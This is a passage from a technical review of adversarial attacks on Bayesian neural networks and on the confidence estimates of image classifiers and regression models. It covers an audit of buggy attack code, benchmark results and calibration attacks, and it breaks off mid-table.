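They then tried to fill the holes by training several dropout networks from different random starting points and pooling their samples, which worked in part. On MNIST, the momentum attack changed 26% of labels at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, compared with 37% for a single dropout network. At $\varepsilon = 0.175$, it changed 79%, compared with 91%. On cats and dogs, with a different architecture from the earlier test, pooling five networks raised the detector's AUC from 0.63 to 0.77. None of these attacks targeted mutual information,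 so the gains are an upper estimate of what the ensemble would achieve against an attacker who knew to target it.

The holes lie far from the data, so they explain confident answers on nonsense images better than they explain ordinary adversarial examples. An attacker limited to small changes produces an image close to a real one, and that image usually lies outside the set of images that the map covers.

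### Examples that are wrong, confident and low in uncertainty

A Gaussian process is a useful test of whether crude inference causes the failure, because its uncertainty normally grows with distance from the data. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) rejected any input whose uncertainty fell outside the range covering 95% of legitimate inputs. This rule worked well on the spam task, except against Carlini–Wagner attacks. Results were mixed on the task of telling 1s from 9s, and poor on telling 3s from 8s and on malware detection. The paper left adaptive attackers to later work.

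A year later the same four researchers built the adaptive attack. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, wrote the attacker's wishes down as an optimisation problem:

$$\begin{aligned}\min_\delta\ & \|\delta\|_2\\ \text{subject to}\ & \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95,\\ & \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x).\end{aligned}$$

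Confidence here means confidence in the wrong class. The second constraint requires the model's uncertainty to be no higher on the altered input than on the original, so any uncertainty threshold that accepts the original must also accept the altered input.

This problem is hard to solve directly for a Bayesian neural network because the network's uncertainty changes too abruptly from one input to the next. Grosse and colleagues therefore solved it for Gaussian process classifiers, whose outputs are smoother, on five small two-class tasks: one on spam, two on pairs of digits and two on pairs of clothing items. The attack succeeded on every input, although confidence often stopped at about 0.948, just short of the target. Most of the altered images still looked like the originals.

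Requiring low uncertainty as well as high confidence barely increased the changes the attacker had to make to the input. When the researchers required only high confidence, the average change per feature on the 3s and 8s was 0.029, compared with 0.030 when they required both. On the 1s and 9s, it was 0.053 in both cases.

They then tested the same examples on Bayesian neural networks that had not been used to create them. The networks misclassified many of the examples, often with high confidence and low uncertainty, and were less confident about some that they classified correctly. The researchers also tried Carlini–Wagner examples built on an ordinary network, and on these the Bayesian networks were generally more confident when they were right, as a detector requires. Tests that use attacks built on ordinary networks can therefore make Bayesian uncertainty look far more reliable than it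 is.

The study is small, with each Gaussian process trained on only 750 examples, and the researchers present the transferred confidence as histograms instead of detection rates. But the study weakens the argument that dropout's gaps are the whole problem, since the attack succeeded completely on a model without dropout.

### Later claims for the detector

Researchers have continued to use Bayesian uncertainty as a detector despite these attacks. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) applies dropout uncertainty to brain recordings and describes density combined with Bayesian uncertainty as the most robust of ten defences against optimisation-based white-box attacks. Carlini and Wagner had also ranked dropout first among the ten defences they tested, but their attack still beat it 98% of the time.

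Mohammad and Bayazıt (2025), in *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair*, make a similar claim for a network that recognises facial attributes in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. FGSM reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 89.7% to 23.7%, BIM reduced it to 0.5%, and PGD reduced it to zero. They report that dropout uncertainty was stable on clean images and rose sharply under attack, and recommend using it to flag suspicious inputs in deployed systems.

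Mohammad and Bayazıt list only FGSM, BIM and PGD as attacks, and they do not describe any of them as targeting uncertainty. They therefore repeat the kind of test that Feinman and colleagues ran in 2017 and do not try the attack across dropout masks. They also give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the rise in uncertainty they describe, so readers cannot tell how many attacked faces a threshold would have caught.

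## Published claims rerun with corrected attacks, and new tests

Some of the encouraging results for Bayesian networks came from weak attacks, and others from faulty code. In 2024, Feng and colleagues looked for every paper that claimed adversarial robustness for Bayesian networks, had public code, and had not yet been refuted. They found three sets of claims. Smith and Gal had reported that dropout uncertainty could help detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Carbone and colleagues, and later Bortolussi and colleagues, had reported that networks trained with HMC or variational inference kept nearly all their accuracy on MNIST under FGSM and PGD. Zhang, Hua and colleagues had reported in 2021 that an extra penalty during training made Bayesian networks more robust. Feng and colleagues found errors in the code behind all three sets, and none of the claims held after the errors were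 corrected.

### Errors that weaken an attack

All of the code applied the softmax function twice. Standard attack packages take logits and apply softmax to them. A Bayesian network usually outputs probabilities, because it averages them over posterior samples, so the package applies softmax a second time. With ten classes, this turns a predicted probability of 100% into 23%, since $e^1/(e^1 + 9e^0) = 0.23$. The loss then stays between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the correct loss has no upper limit.

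Suppose an attack has pushed the true class down to 1% and a wrong class up to 99%. The correct loss still has a slope of 0.99 with respect to the gap between the two logits, but the loss that applies softmax twice has a slope of about 0.01. The smaller slope doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, unless the slope rounds to zero. With more than two classes, though, the second softmax can also change the direction of the attack.

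Carbone and colleagues' attack also averaged the gradients of the individual samples' losses, when it should have followed the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. For example, three posterior samples might give the true class probabilities of 0.01, 0.95 and 0.95, which average 64%, so the label is still right. If a step to the right lowers the first sample's logit by one unit and raises the other two by the same amount, the first sample's loss has a slope of 0.99 and the others have slopes of −0.05 each, so the averaged gradient points right. An attacker who follows it keeps attacking the one sample that is already wrong, while the average rises towards 67% and the network looks robust. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss points left from the start, and four units in that direction the average is 29% and the label is wrong.

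Very large logits caused a more basic failure. If the top class leads another by 150, the other's probability is about $10^{-65}$, but the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores zero, the gradient is exactly zero, and FGSM returns the image unaltered. The test then counts a correct answer on that image as a successful defence. Feng and colleagues avoided this by dividing the logits by 100 while they built the attack, then testing the resulting images on the original network. Dividing by 100 reduces a lead of 150 to 1.5, which gives a usable gradient.

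The same problem occurs outside Bayesian work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks networks that read marks on voting ballots. It attributes zero gradients in two of its models to floating-point limits at maximal confidence. The attack worked again with a different loss function. High confidence can therefore make a network look robust in a careless test, which complicates the study of confidence under attack.

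Smith and Gal's code had two further problems. It left the network's batch normalisation in training mode, and it ran the clean, noisy and attacked photographs in separate groups. In training mode, batch normalisation subtracts each feature's average over the images processed together, then divides by their spread. If a feature averages 2 in a clean group and 5 in an attacked one, an image with a value of 3 becomes +1 in the clean group and −2 in the attacked one, before the division. An image's uncertainty score therefore depends on the other images in its group, so the detector may partly be recognising the group.

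The code also clipped the noisy photographs to the range from 0 to 1, although their pixel values ran up to 255. This erased most of the picture and left the noisy images nearly identical, with very low uncertainty. Noisy images counted as legitimate, so accepting them raised the detector's score. If half the legitimate images are erased this way and the detector always accepts them, it can guess on the other half and still reach an AUC of 0.75, which is higher than the best AUC Smith and Gal reported, 0.71.

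Zhang and colleagues' code took its gradient from one randomly drawn network instead of the average over networks. It also gave PGD a step size of at least 10,000, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. At every step, the projection therefore moves almost every pixel to one end of its permitted range, so the attack jumps between extremes instead of settling on values in between.

### What the corrected attacks found

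For the MNIST networks, the accuracy figures are:

| Inference | Clean, rerun | FGSM, reported | FGSM, rerun | PGD, reported | PGD, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

In the original experiments, Carbone and colleagues also tried random noise, shifting each pixel up or down at random by the full budget. This reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%, while PGD left it at 97.0%. An attack is supposed to find the worst change within the budget, but PGD did less damage than random noise, so 97.0% could not have been the network's worst-case accuracy. Carbone and colleagues had taken the comparison as support for their theorem.

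The table overstates the effect of the bugs because the attack budget also changed. Carbone and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 15 PGD steps on 500 images, while the rerun used the more common $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 40 steps. Part of the fall from 97.0% to 2.19% must come from the larger budget, but the audit gives no estimate of how much.

Two other results hold the budget fixed. For Zhang and colleagues' network on MNIST, the accuracies were:

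| Budget | FGSM, original code | FGSM, corrected | PGD, original code | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 44.23% | 24.04% | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| 0.3 | 25.30% | 8.63% | 3.64% | 0.04% |

The original PGD attack had already broken this network fairly thoroughly, so the corrections made less difference here. They made more difference to the code that Matthew Wicker and colleagues released in 2021 for a certified training method. That code also applied softmax twice and averaged gradients. Feng and colleagues report that it gives an HMC network 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and that the correct figure is around 6%.

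Feng and colleagues kept Smith and Gal's budget of 10/255 for the photographs of cats and dogs. After the corrections, ten-step PGD made dropout uncertainty no better than random at detecting attacked photographs, and mutual information did no better than total entropy. With 40 steps, the detector rejected more clean photographs than attacked ones. The gradients were still shrinking during this attack, so Feng and colleagues built a stronger one that first attacked the network with dropout switched off, then used the result as the starting point for an attack on uncertainty. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector failed again.

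Feng and colleagues drew up a set of rules for anyone testing a Bayesian network:

- Attack the loss of the averaged prediction, and make sure softmax is applied only once.
- Freeze the normalisation layers, but leave dropout and other random parts of the network running.
- Watch the gradients during the attack. They should never vanish.
- Raise the budget until the network breaks. If pixels can change by any amount, the attacker can replace a 7 with a 1, so accuracy that stays high means the attack is faulty.
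- If the network still holds, attack an ordinary network built from the posterior's parameters, or a few fixed samples.
- If PGD fails, try a stronger standard suite such as AutoAttack.
- Aim the attack at whatever the system actually relies on. If it rejects uncertain inputs, attack the uncertainty as well as the label.

Most of these cost very little to follow. The check on gradients alone would probably have exposed the problem in the MNIST experiments.

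### Label accuracy in a new benchmark

Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks, because faults in the earlier evidence don't show that such networks are fragile. They compared HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference, which they describe as the state of the art among approximations. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and a ResNet-18 on those two datasets and CIFAR-10. They used HMC only on the smaller network. The attacker had full access to the network and its posterior, took 40 PGD steps, and used ten posterior samples at each step.

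This is the accuracy on attacked images, with the convolutional network for the first two datasets and the ResNet for the third:

| Method | MNIST, FGSM (ε = 0.3) | MNIST, PGD (ε = 0.3) | FashionMNIST, PGD (ε = 0.1) | CIFAR-10, PGD (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.6% | 6.7% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field variational | 2.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
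| Function-space variational | 41.9% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

Clean accuracy was above 99% on MNIST and above 92% on the other two. Under PGD, every method's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing, and the ordinary network did at least as well as the Bayesian ones on the first two datasets. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

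Any network without special training tends to collapse at budgets this large, so a difference could appear only at smaller ones. Feng and colleagues checked this by varying the budget, the random seed and training settings such as the prior variance. Accuracy at small budgets depended heavily on those choices, and the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage. Arno Blaas had reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 Oxford thesis, where an HMC network and an ordinary one were about equally robust on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

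For labels, then, the evidence is about as clear as it gets in this field.

### Detecting attacked images

The detection test used a set of half clean and half attacked images, and the system rejected images in order of predictive entropy, most uncertain first. Average selective accuracy is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the model classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image incorrectly, accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the attacked images first, raising accuracy to 100% once half the set is rejected. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first, lowering accuracy to 0%. Random rejection keeps it at 50%.

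Feng and colleagues put the best and worst possible scores at 87.5 and 12.5 by assuming that accuracy changes linearly as images are rejected. The change is actually nonlinear. When a perfect detector has rejected a share $r$ of the images, accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$, and averaging this gives a best score of about 84.7. The worst is about 15.3. The difference is small, but some of the scores below are closer to the worst possible score than the 12.5 figure suggests.

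FGSM, a one-step attack, leaves some predictions correct, so random rejection scores above 50. The baseline in the third column is therefore the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, rather than 50. "PGD+" is an adaptive attack that takes 40 steps to change the label and then 40 more to lower the entropy, while staying within the attack budget.

| Data and method | FGSM | Random rejection under FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
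|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7 | 60 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3 | 55 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST, mean-field | 75.0 | 51 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST, function-space | 88.5 | 71 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2 | 63 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 75.3 | 56 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST, mean-field | 62.0 | 53 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| FashionMNIST, function-space | 69.6 | 58 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
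| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0 | 60 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10, mean-field | 82.4 | 66 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85.2 | 69 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

All three approximations failed badly under plain PGD, even though it targets only the label. Their scores are well below 50, so a system that used them to reject uncertain inputs would throw out clean images and keep attacked ones.

Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing, but HMC did not fail completely. On MNIST, it scored 63.2 under PGD and 60.2 under PGD+, so its uncertainty still carried some information about which images had been attacked. General sensitivity to disturbance doesn't explain this, since HMC scored 99.95 when the second half of the test set contained random noise instead of an attack. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored slightly below random but still much better than the approximations. The one-step results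 are all good, which helps explain why the early FGSM experiments looked so promising.

The benchmark also reports the average negative log-likelihood of the images that remain after rejection, which comes closer to measuring confidence. This is the cross-entropy loss, so confident mistakes dominate it. On MNIST under PGD, it was 4.1 for HMC and between 7.5 and 10.4 for the approximations. A loss of 4.1 corresponds to giving the true class a probability of about 0.017, and 10.4 to about 0.00003. Some of HMC's advantage comes from rejecting more of the attacked images, but the network is confidently wrong in both cases.

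I would not conclude much from HMC's lead. The experiment trained the HMC networks on only 10,000 MNIST images to save memory, and less data should leave the posterior wider and the uncertainty higher. The sampling was also brief, so the 100 samples kept may cover a small part of the posterior. Each new sample came from 20 steps of size 0.001, which move a typical weight by only about 0.02 if the simulated particle has unit mass. The paper's main table lists the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST as 99.26%, but its appendix lists it as about 96%.

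The network was also tiny. Feng and colleagues report 100,000 weights, though the layer sizes they list imply more than 400,000. They leave open how a larger HMC network would behave. The HMC network in Carbone and colleagues' experiments had about 1.8 million weights. Its labels failed just as completely when Feng and colleagues corrected the attack, but they didn't test it as a detector.

If better inference solved the problem, one might also expect the best approximation to beat the others. Feng and colleagues suggest that function-space inference does so on the larger ResNet, but their CIFAR-10 scores don't really support this, because all three methods scored between 19.7 and 20.1 under PGD+. On MNIST with the smaller network, function-space inference had the lowest score.

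### Detecting unfamiliar images

Bayesian networks have a stronger record of detecting inputs of the wrong kind, such as a photograph of a shoe shown to a network that reads digits. Feng and colleagues were the first to test whether an attacker could prevent Bayesian networks from detecting such inputs. They mixed equal numbers of MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing images, counted every answer about clothing as wrong, and let the attacker lower the network's entropy on the clothing only. They did the reverse for a network trained on clothing, and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10.

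Without an attack, average selective accuracy was about 84 on MNIST, close to the maximum, and between 75 and 81 on the other two datasets. After PGD, the three approximations scored between 15.2 and 21.4 on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 they were all within 0.1 of 15.3, the lowest score possible, so they accepted nearly every attacked house-number image before any genuine CIFAR-10 image. HMC scored 47.2 on MNIST and 45.1 on FashionMNIST, slightly worse than random.

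Here the attack only has to make the network assign high confidence to any digit class. It doesn't need to change the predicted label, because no digit label is correct for an image of a shoe.

### How an ordinary network compares as a detector

The benchmark gives an ordinary network's accuracy under attack but not its score as a detector. A system can also use an ordinary network's entropy to reject inputs, so a Bayesian score of 25 could be better than the ordinary network's score, the same or worse.

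An earlier experiment partly fills the gap. *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) attacked three versions of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10: an ordinary network, one using Monte Carlo dropout, and one using SWAG, which records the weights at intervals during training and fits a Gaussian to them as a rough posterior. The attack was PGD with ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about three times the usual budget for CIFAR-10 if pixels run from 0 to 1. The detection score was entropy.

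| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.06% | 1.15% | 0.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.22% | 1.94% | 0.37 |
| SWAG | 96.53% | 0.55% | 0.74 |

Accuracy collapsed for the ordinary network, dropout and SWAG, as in the later benchmark. The ordinary network was by far the worst at detecting attacks, with higher entropy on a clean image than on an attacked one 86% of the time. Dropout was less bad but still worse than guessing, and SWAG was clearly better than guessing. So approximate Bayesian inference improved confidence estimates under this particular attack, but not accuracy.

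The improvement may disappear under a better attack. Mitros and colleagues don't describe their attack as targeting the uncertainty or the averaged prediction, and adaptive attacks had already defeated dropout. Nobody seems to have compared SWAG with an ordinary network under an attack like PGD+.

A non-Bayesian defence did much better in the same experiment. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This raised the ordinary network's AUC from 0.14 to 0.998, although accuracy under attack reached only 11.4%. Dropping activations makes the network's output jump as the input changes, which can obscure gradients, so the AUC needs an adaptive test too. Still, the result shows that a very high detection score under standard PGD is easy to obtain.

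With no attacker involved, Bayesian methods brought modest gains on unfamiliar images. Averaged over 12 pairs of datasets, the AUC based on entropy was 2.8% higher for dropout and 6.6% higher for SWAG than for the ordinary network.

### Attacks on exact posteriors and on regression

Most of these failures could still be due to approximate inference. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) includes models whose posterior has an exact formula, so approximate inference can't explain any failures there.

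Its attacks are more general than FGSM or PGD. The attacker picks any quantity $g$ that the user will average over the posterior, such as a predicted value or an expected profit, and a target $G^*$ for that average. The attack then solves

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon}\; \bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}[g(x',y)] - G^*\bigr\|^2 .$$

The gradient of this objective is the product of two terms, the difference between the average prediction and the target, and the gradient of the average prediction. The attack estimates the two terms from separate sets of posterior samples, because using the same set for both would bias the product. A second version targets the whole predictive distribution, so the attacker can choose how uncertain the model should appear as well as what it should predict.

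In Bayesian linear regression, the averaged prediction is $\mu^\top x$, where $\mu$ is the posterior mean of the weights. The attacker can move it by at most $\varepsilon\|\mu\|_2$. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero and the same variance for every weight, $\mu$ is the weight vector that ordinary regression with weight decay finds. The two techniques therefore give the same prediction, and an attacker can shift it by the same amount. Averaging over the posterior adds only an estimate of the prediction's spread.

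Tests on three public datasets confirm that the shift can be large. The attacker tried to push each prediction to twice the average value in the training data. The figures are root-mean-square distances, first from the attacker's target and then from the truth:

| Data | Distance from target, no attack | Distance from target, ε = 0.5 | Error, no attack | Error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 4.75 |
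| Heating load of buildings | 5.96 | 3.52 | 0.80 | 2.90 |
| California house prices | 2.27 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 2.37 |

For house prices, a budget of 0.2 was already enough to bring the average distance from the target down to 0.36.

Uncertainty was harder to manipulate in these simple models. In a synthetic problem with 1,000 data points and two independent inputs, nearly all the uncertainty came from noise in the outcome, which an attacker cannot affect by changing the inputs. When the two inputs were highly correlated, the attacker could raise the uncertainty by moving them to combinations that were rare in the data.

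The attacker could shift a neural network's predictions further. In a hypothetical fraud, a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency that uses a Bayesian neural network with three hidden units, sampled with a self-tuning version of HMC. With a budget of 0.5, the attack raised the wine's expected value from about 1.4 to the winery's target of 3. An attack on the whole predictive distribution, with a budget of 0.7, raised the probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 from nearly zero to above 0.9. The network is tiny, but this kind of sampling should work best on small networks.

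The winery could attack the agency's model without full knowledge of it. An attack built on a different architecture worked almost as well as one built on the real network. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker with a third of the training data missed the target value by 0.73 on average, and one who knew only the seven most useful of the 11 measurements missed by 0.43. Secrecy helped more in the synthetic regression problem, where an attacker with different data and a different prior never raised the model's uncertainty as intended.

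The study's attack on the entropy of an MNIST network used letters from A to J as the unfamiliar inputs. Raising the network's entropy on digits was easier than lowering it on letters. But at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, lowering the entropy on letters was enough to remove most of the difference in entropy between digits and letters.

### Later tests and the response to the audit

A few months later, the same three researchers ran a more standard test in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025). They trained a convolutional network on MNIST with variational inference and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD at a Euclidean budget of 2. Accuracy fell from 96% to 6%. The average negative log-likelihood rose from 0.12 to 16.33, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in ten million for the true class. This agrees with what Feng and colleagues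 found using a different network and a different measure of perturbation size.

Arce and colleagues report that the undefended network kept 53% accuracy under an attack they call PGD+. This result doesn't show how well the network would resist the original PGD+, an adaptive attack, because their second stage raises entropy whereas the original's lowers it. Raising entropy makes the network less confident in its mistake and can restore the right label.

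There seems to be no published rebuttal of the audit and no full rerun of its benchmark. Some researchers still don't measure what the audit recommends. For example, *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) tests new priors on a small breast cancer dataset by running FGSM separately on each of 100 posterior samples and combining the outcomes. This estimates how often a single sampled network withstands a one-step attack. But a doctor using the system would see the averaged prediction, and an attacker who knew that would target the average.

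## Attacks that change confidence and leave the answer alone

Most attacks on classifiers aim to change the predicted label. An attacker can also change only the confidence, which is easier. Confidence depends on how far an input lies from the decision boundary, so moving inputs without crossing the boundary ruins the confidence estimates but leaves accuracy unchanged.

Suppose a two-class network classifies one image correctly with a logit of 4 (98% confidence) and another incorrectly with a logit of 1 (73%). An attacker who can shift each logit by at most 3.5 cannot change the first label, but can lower the first logit to 0.5 and raise the second to 4.5. The network is then 62% confident in its right answer and 99% confident in its wrong one, and its accuracy is unchanged.

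### Reversing the order of confidence

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, turned this idea into an attack. It takes a single step, as FGSM does, but follows the gradient of the confidence $\hat p$ in the predicted class instead of the gradient of the loss:

$$\tilde x = \begin{cases} x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \hat p) & \text{if the prediction is right,}\\ x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \hat p) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

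If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unchanged if every attempt fails. Accuracy therefore stays the same for any deterministic network. The attacker needs to know which predictions are correct, but could estimate this using another accurate model.

They tested the attack on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. To measure the damage to selective prediction, they averaged the error rate on accepted images over all rejection rates, much as Feng and colleagues averaged accuracy. For a network with an overall error rate of $e$, a random order gives an average of $e$. The worst order puts all the mistakes first and gives an average, over the accepted share $c$, of

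$$e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\,(1-\ln e).$$

These are the results for a white-box attacker, with the random and worst values worked out from each network's error rate:

| Network and confidence measure | Clean | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 24.0% | 58.2% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s, softmax | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% | 22.2% | 55.6% |
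| MobileNetV2, softmax | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 28.2% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout entropy | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% | 28.2% | 63.8% |
| MobileNetV2, dropout variance | 12.0% | 37.1% | 62.4% | 28.4% | 64.1% |

At the larger budget, the attack almost completely reversed the order. On another network, EfficientNet, nearly all of the 20% most confident predictions were wrong, although it still classified 77.7% of the images correctly.

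Monte Carlo dropout gave almost no protection against a white-box attack. The figures in the table come from an attack on a single pass with dropout switched off, which also worked against the average over dropout passes. Attacking the averaged entropy directly did slightly less damage at the larger budget (58.8%). The variance between passes, which measures epistemic uncertainty, failed as badly as the entropy under attack and ranked clean images less well.

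At the smaller budget, the ensemble's average error was half that of a single ResNet-50, and larger ensembles resisted more than smaller ones, but most of this advantage disappeared at the larger budget. Both budgets are small by the usual standards. One brightness level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the larger budget, $\varepsilon = 0.005$, is just over one level, while attacks on CIFAR-10 commonly use eight. Saving the image in 8 bits would erase a change of 0.0005, the smaller budget, so the larger one is the more realistic test.

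An attacker without access to the network can build the perturbation on other networks. With ten ResNet-50s as stand-ins and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the average error rose to 31.8% for MobileNetV2's softmax confidence and 27.5% for its dropout entropy. Dropout gave some protection here, but its ranking was still about as good as random.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training when to reject an input. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among the images that one version accepted rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. Attacking the softmax output did more damage than attacking the part of the network that decides what to reject.

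### Four attacks on calibration

A reversed order makes confidence thresholds useless, but it does not show how large the gap between confidence and accuracy is. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) measured that gap in *Calibration Attacks*, using four attacks that leave the predicted label unchanged. The underconfidence attack lowers confidence on every input, and the overconfidence attack raises it. The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones, as Galil and El-Yaniv's attack does. The random confidence attack picks a random target confidence for each input and moves the model's confidence towards it.

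They attacked a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), an attention-based network, on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German road signs). The main tests used a black-box method called Square Attack. It tries random square patches of altered pixels and keeps a patch if it moves confidence the right way without changing the label. The attacker had a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and up to 1,000 tries per image. ECE on 500 test images from each dataset was:

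| Network and data | Accuracy | Clean | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
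| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

These networks were all trained with a weight decay of 0.0005, so an ordinary amount of decay does not prevent the damage. Nobody seems to have repeated the attacks with other amounts.

The overconfidence attack lowered ECE in four of the six cases. The ViT on CIFAR-100, for example, was underconfident before the attack, averaging 88.2% confidence at 93.5% accuracy. The attack raised its average confidence to 97.4%, which is closer to its accuracy. But the attack is designed to raise confidence on mistakes as well, and an engineer who monitored only ECE would have seen an improvement.

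Lowering confidence took fewer tries than raising it. For ResNet predictions on CIFAR-100 that started near 90% confidence, the attacker needed an average of 8.5 tries to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by ten. The softmax function probably explains part of this. With two classes, lowering confidence from 90% to 80% takes a change of 0.8 in the logit, while raising it from 90% to 99% takes 2.4.

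Obadinma and colleagues also built a white-box version from PGD, but it often did less damage than the black-box one. The white-box maximum miscalibration attack raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to only 0.187, compared with 0.606 for the black-box version. An attacker who knows more about the model should do at least as well, so the white-box figures can't be the worst case. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the steps they took to stop PGD from changing labels, which discarded many of its strongest updates.

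Existing detectors of attacked images were worse at detecting the calibration attacks than ordinary ones, though the gap varied a lot. On CIFAR-100, one detector's AUC fell from 0.90 on the ordinary Square Attack to 0.55 on the maximum miscalibration version, barely better than guessing. Another detector's AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.894. On the road signs, a third detector caught the white-box version almost as well as ordinary PGD.

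A further test used an ensemble that averaged the outputs of a ViT and a ResNet, on images that the white-box underconfidence attack had built against the ViT alone. The ensemble's ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048, but this small rise hides a large loss of accuracy. Average confidence fell from 92.0% to 63.7%, and because ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, accuracy must have fallen below 69%. The attack held only the ViT's labels fixed, and it evidently changed many of the ensemble's.

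### The worst case

How high can ECE go if the labels must stay the same? Let $c_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaging within bins can cancel errors but never create them, so

$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,|c_i - \hat p_i| .$$

A wrong prediction contributes at most 1, when its confidence is 100%. A correct prediction contributes at most $1 - 1/K$, because the top class out of $K$ cannot have a probability below $1/K$. If the network's accuracy is $q$, the total is at most

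$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1-\frac1K\right) = 1-\frac{q}{K}.$$

An attacker reaches this limit by giving every wrong prediction full confidence and every correct one a confidence of almost exactly $1/K$, which puts the two groups in different bins. For a network that is 80% accurate on ten classes, the limit is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Lowering every confidence would give at most $q - 1/K = 0.70$, and raising every confidence would give $1 - q = 0.20$.

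High accuracy hardly lowers the limit on calibration error, which is 0.90 even for a perfect classifier with ten classes. The number of classes matters more. At 80% accuracy, the limit is 0.60 with two classes and 0.992 with a hundred.

The limit on ECE does not account for the perturbation budget. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100 it is 0.991, and the attack reached 0.606. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of tries, but their attack also optimizes the wrong objective. To lower confidence, it shrinks the gap between the two most probable classes and stops when the gap is below 0.01. It can stop with two classes at almost 50% each, even though the lowest possible confidence is 1%. If every correct prediction ended at 50% and every wrong one at 100%, ECE would be 0.56, which is close to the measured value. A better objective might therefore raise ECE considerably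 more within the same budget.

### Recalibration and other defences

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to recalibrate a trained network on held-out data. Splines fit a flexible curve from confidence to accuracy, and multi-domain temperature scaling tries to choose a suitable temperature for each input. Obadinma and colleagues tested all three under the maximum miscalibration attack, along with several defences. For the ResNet, ECE before and after the attack was:

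| Method | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
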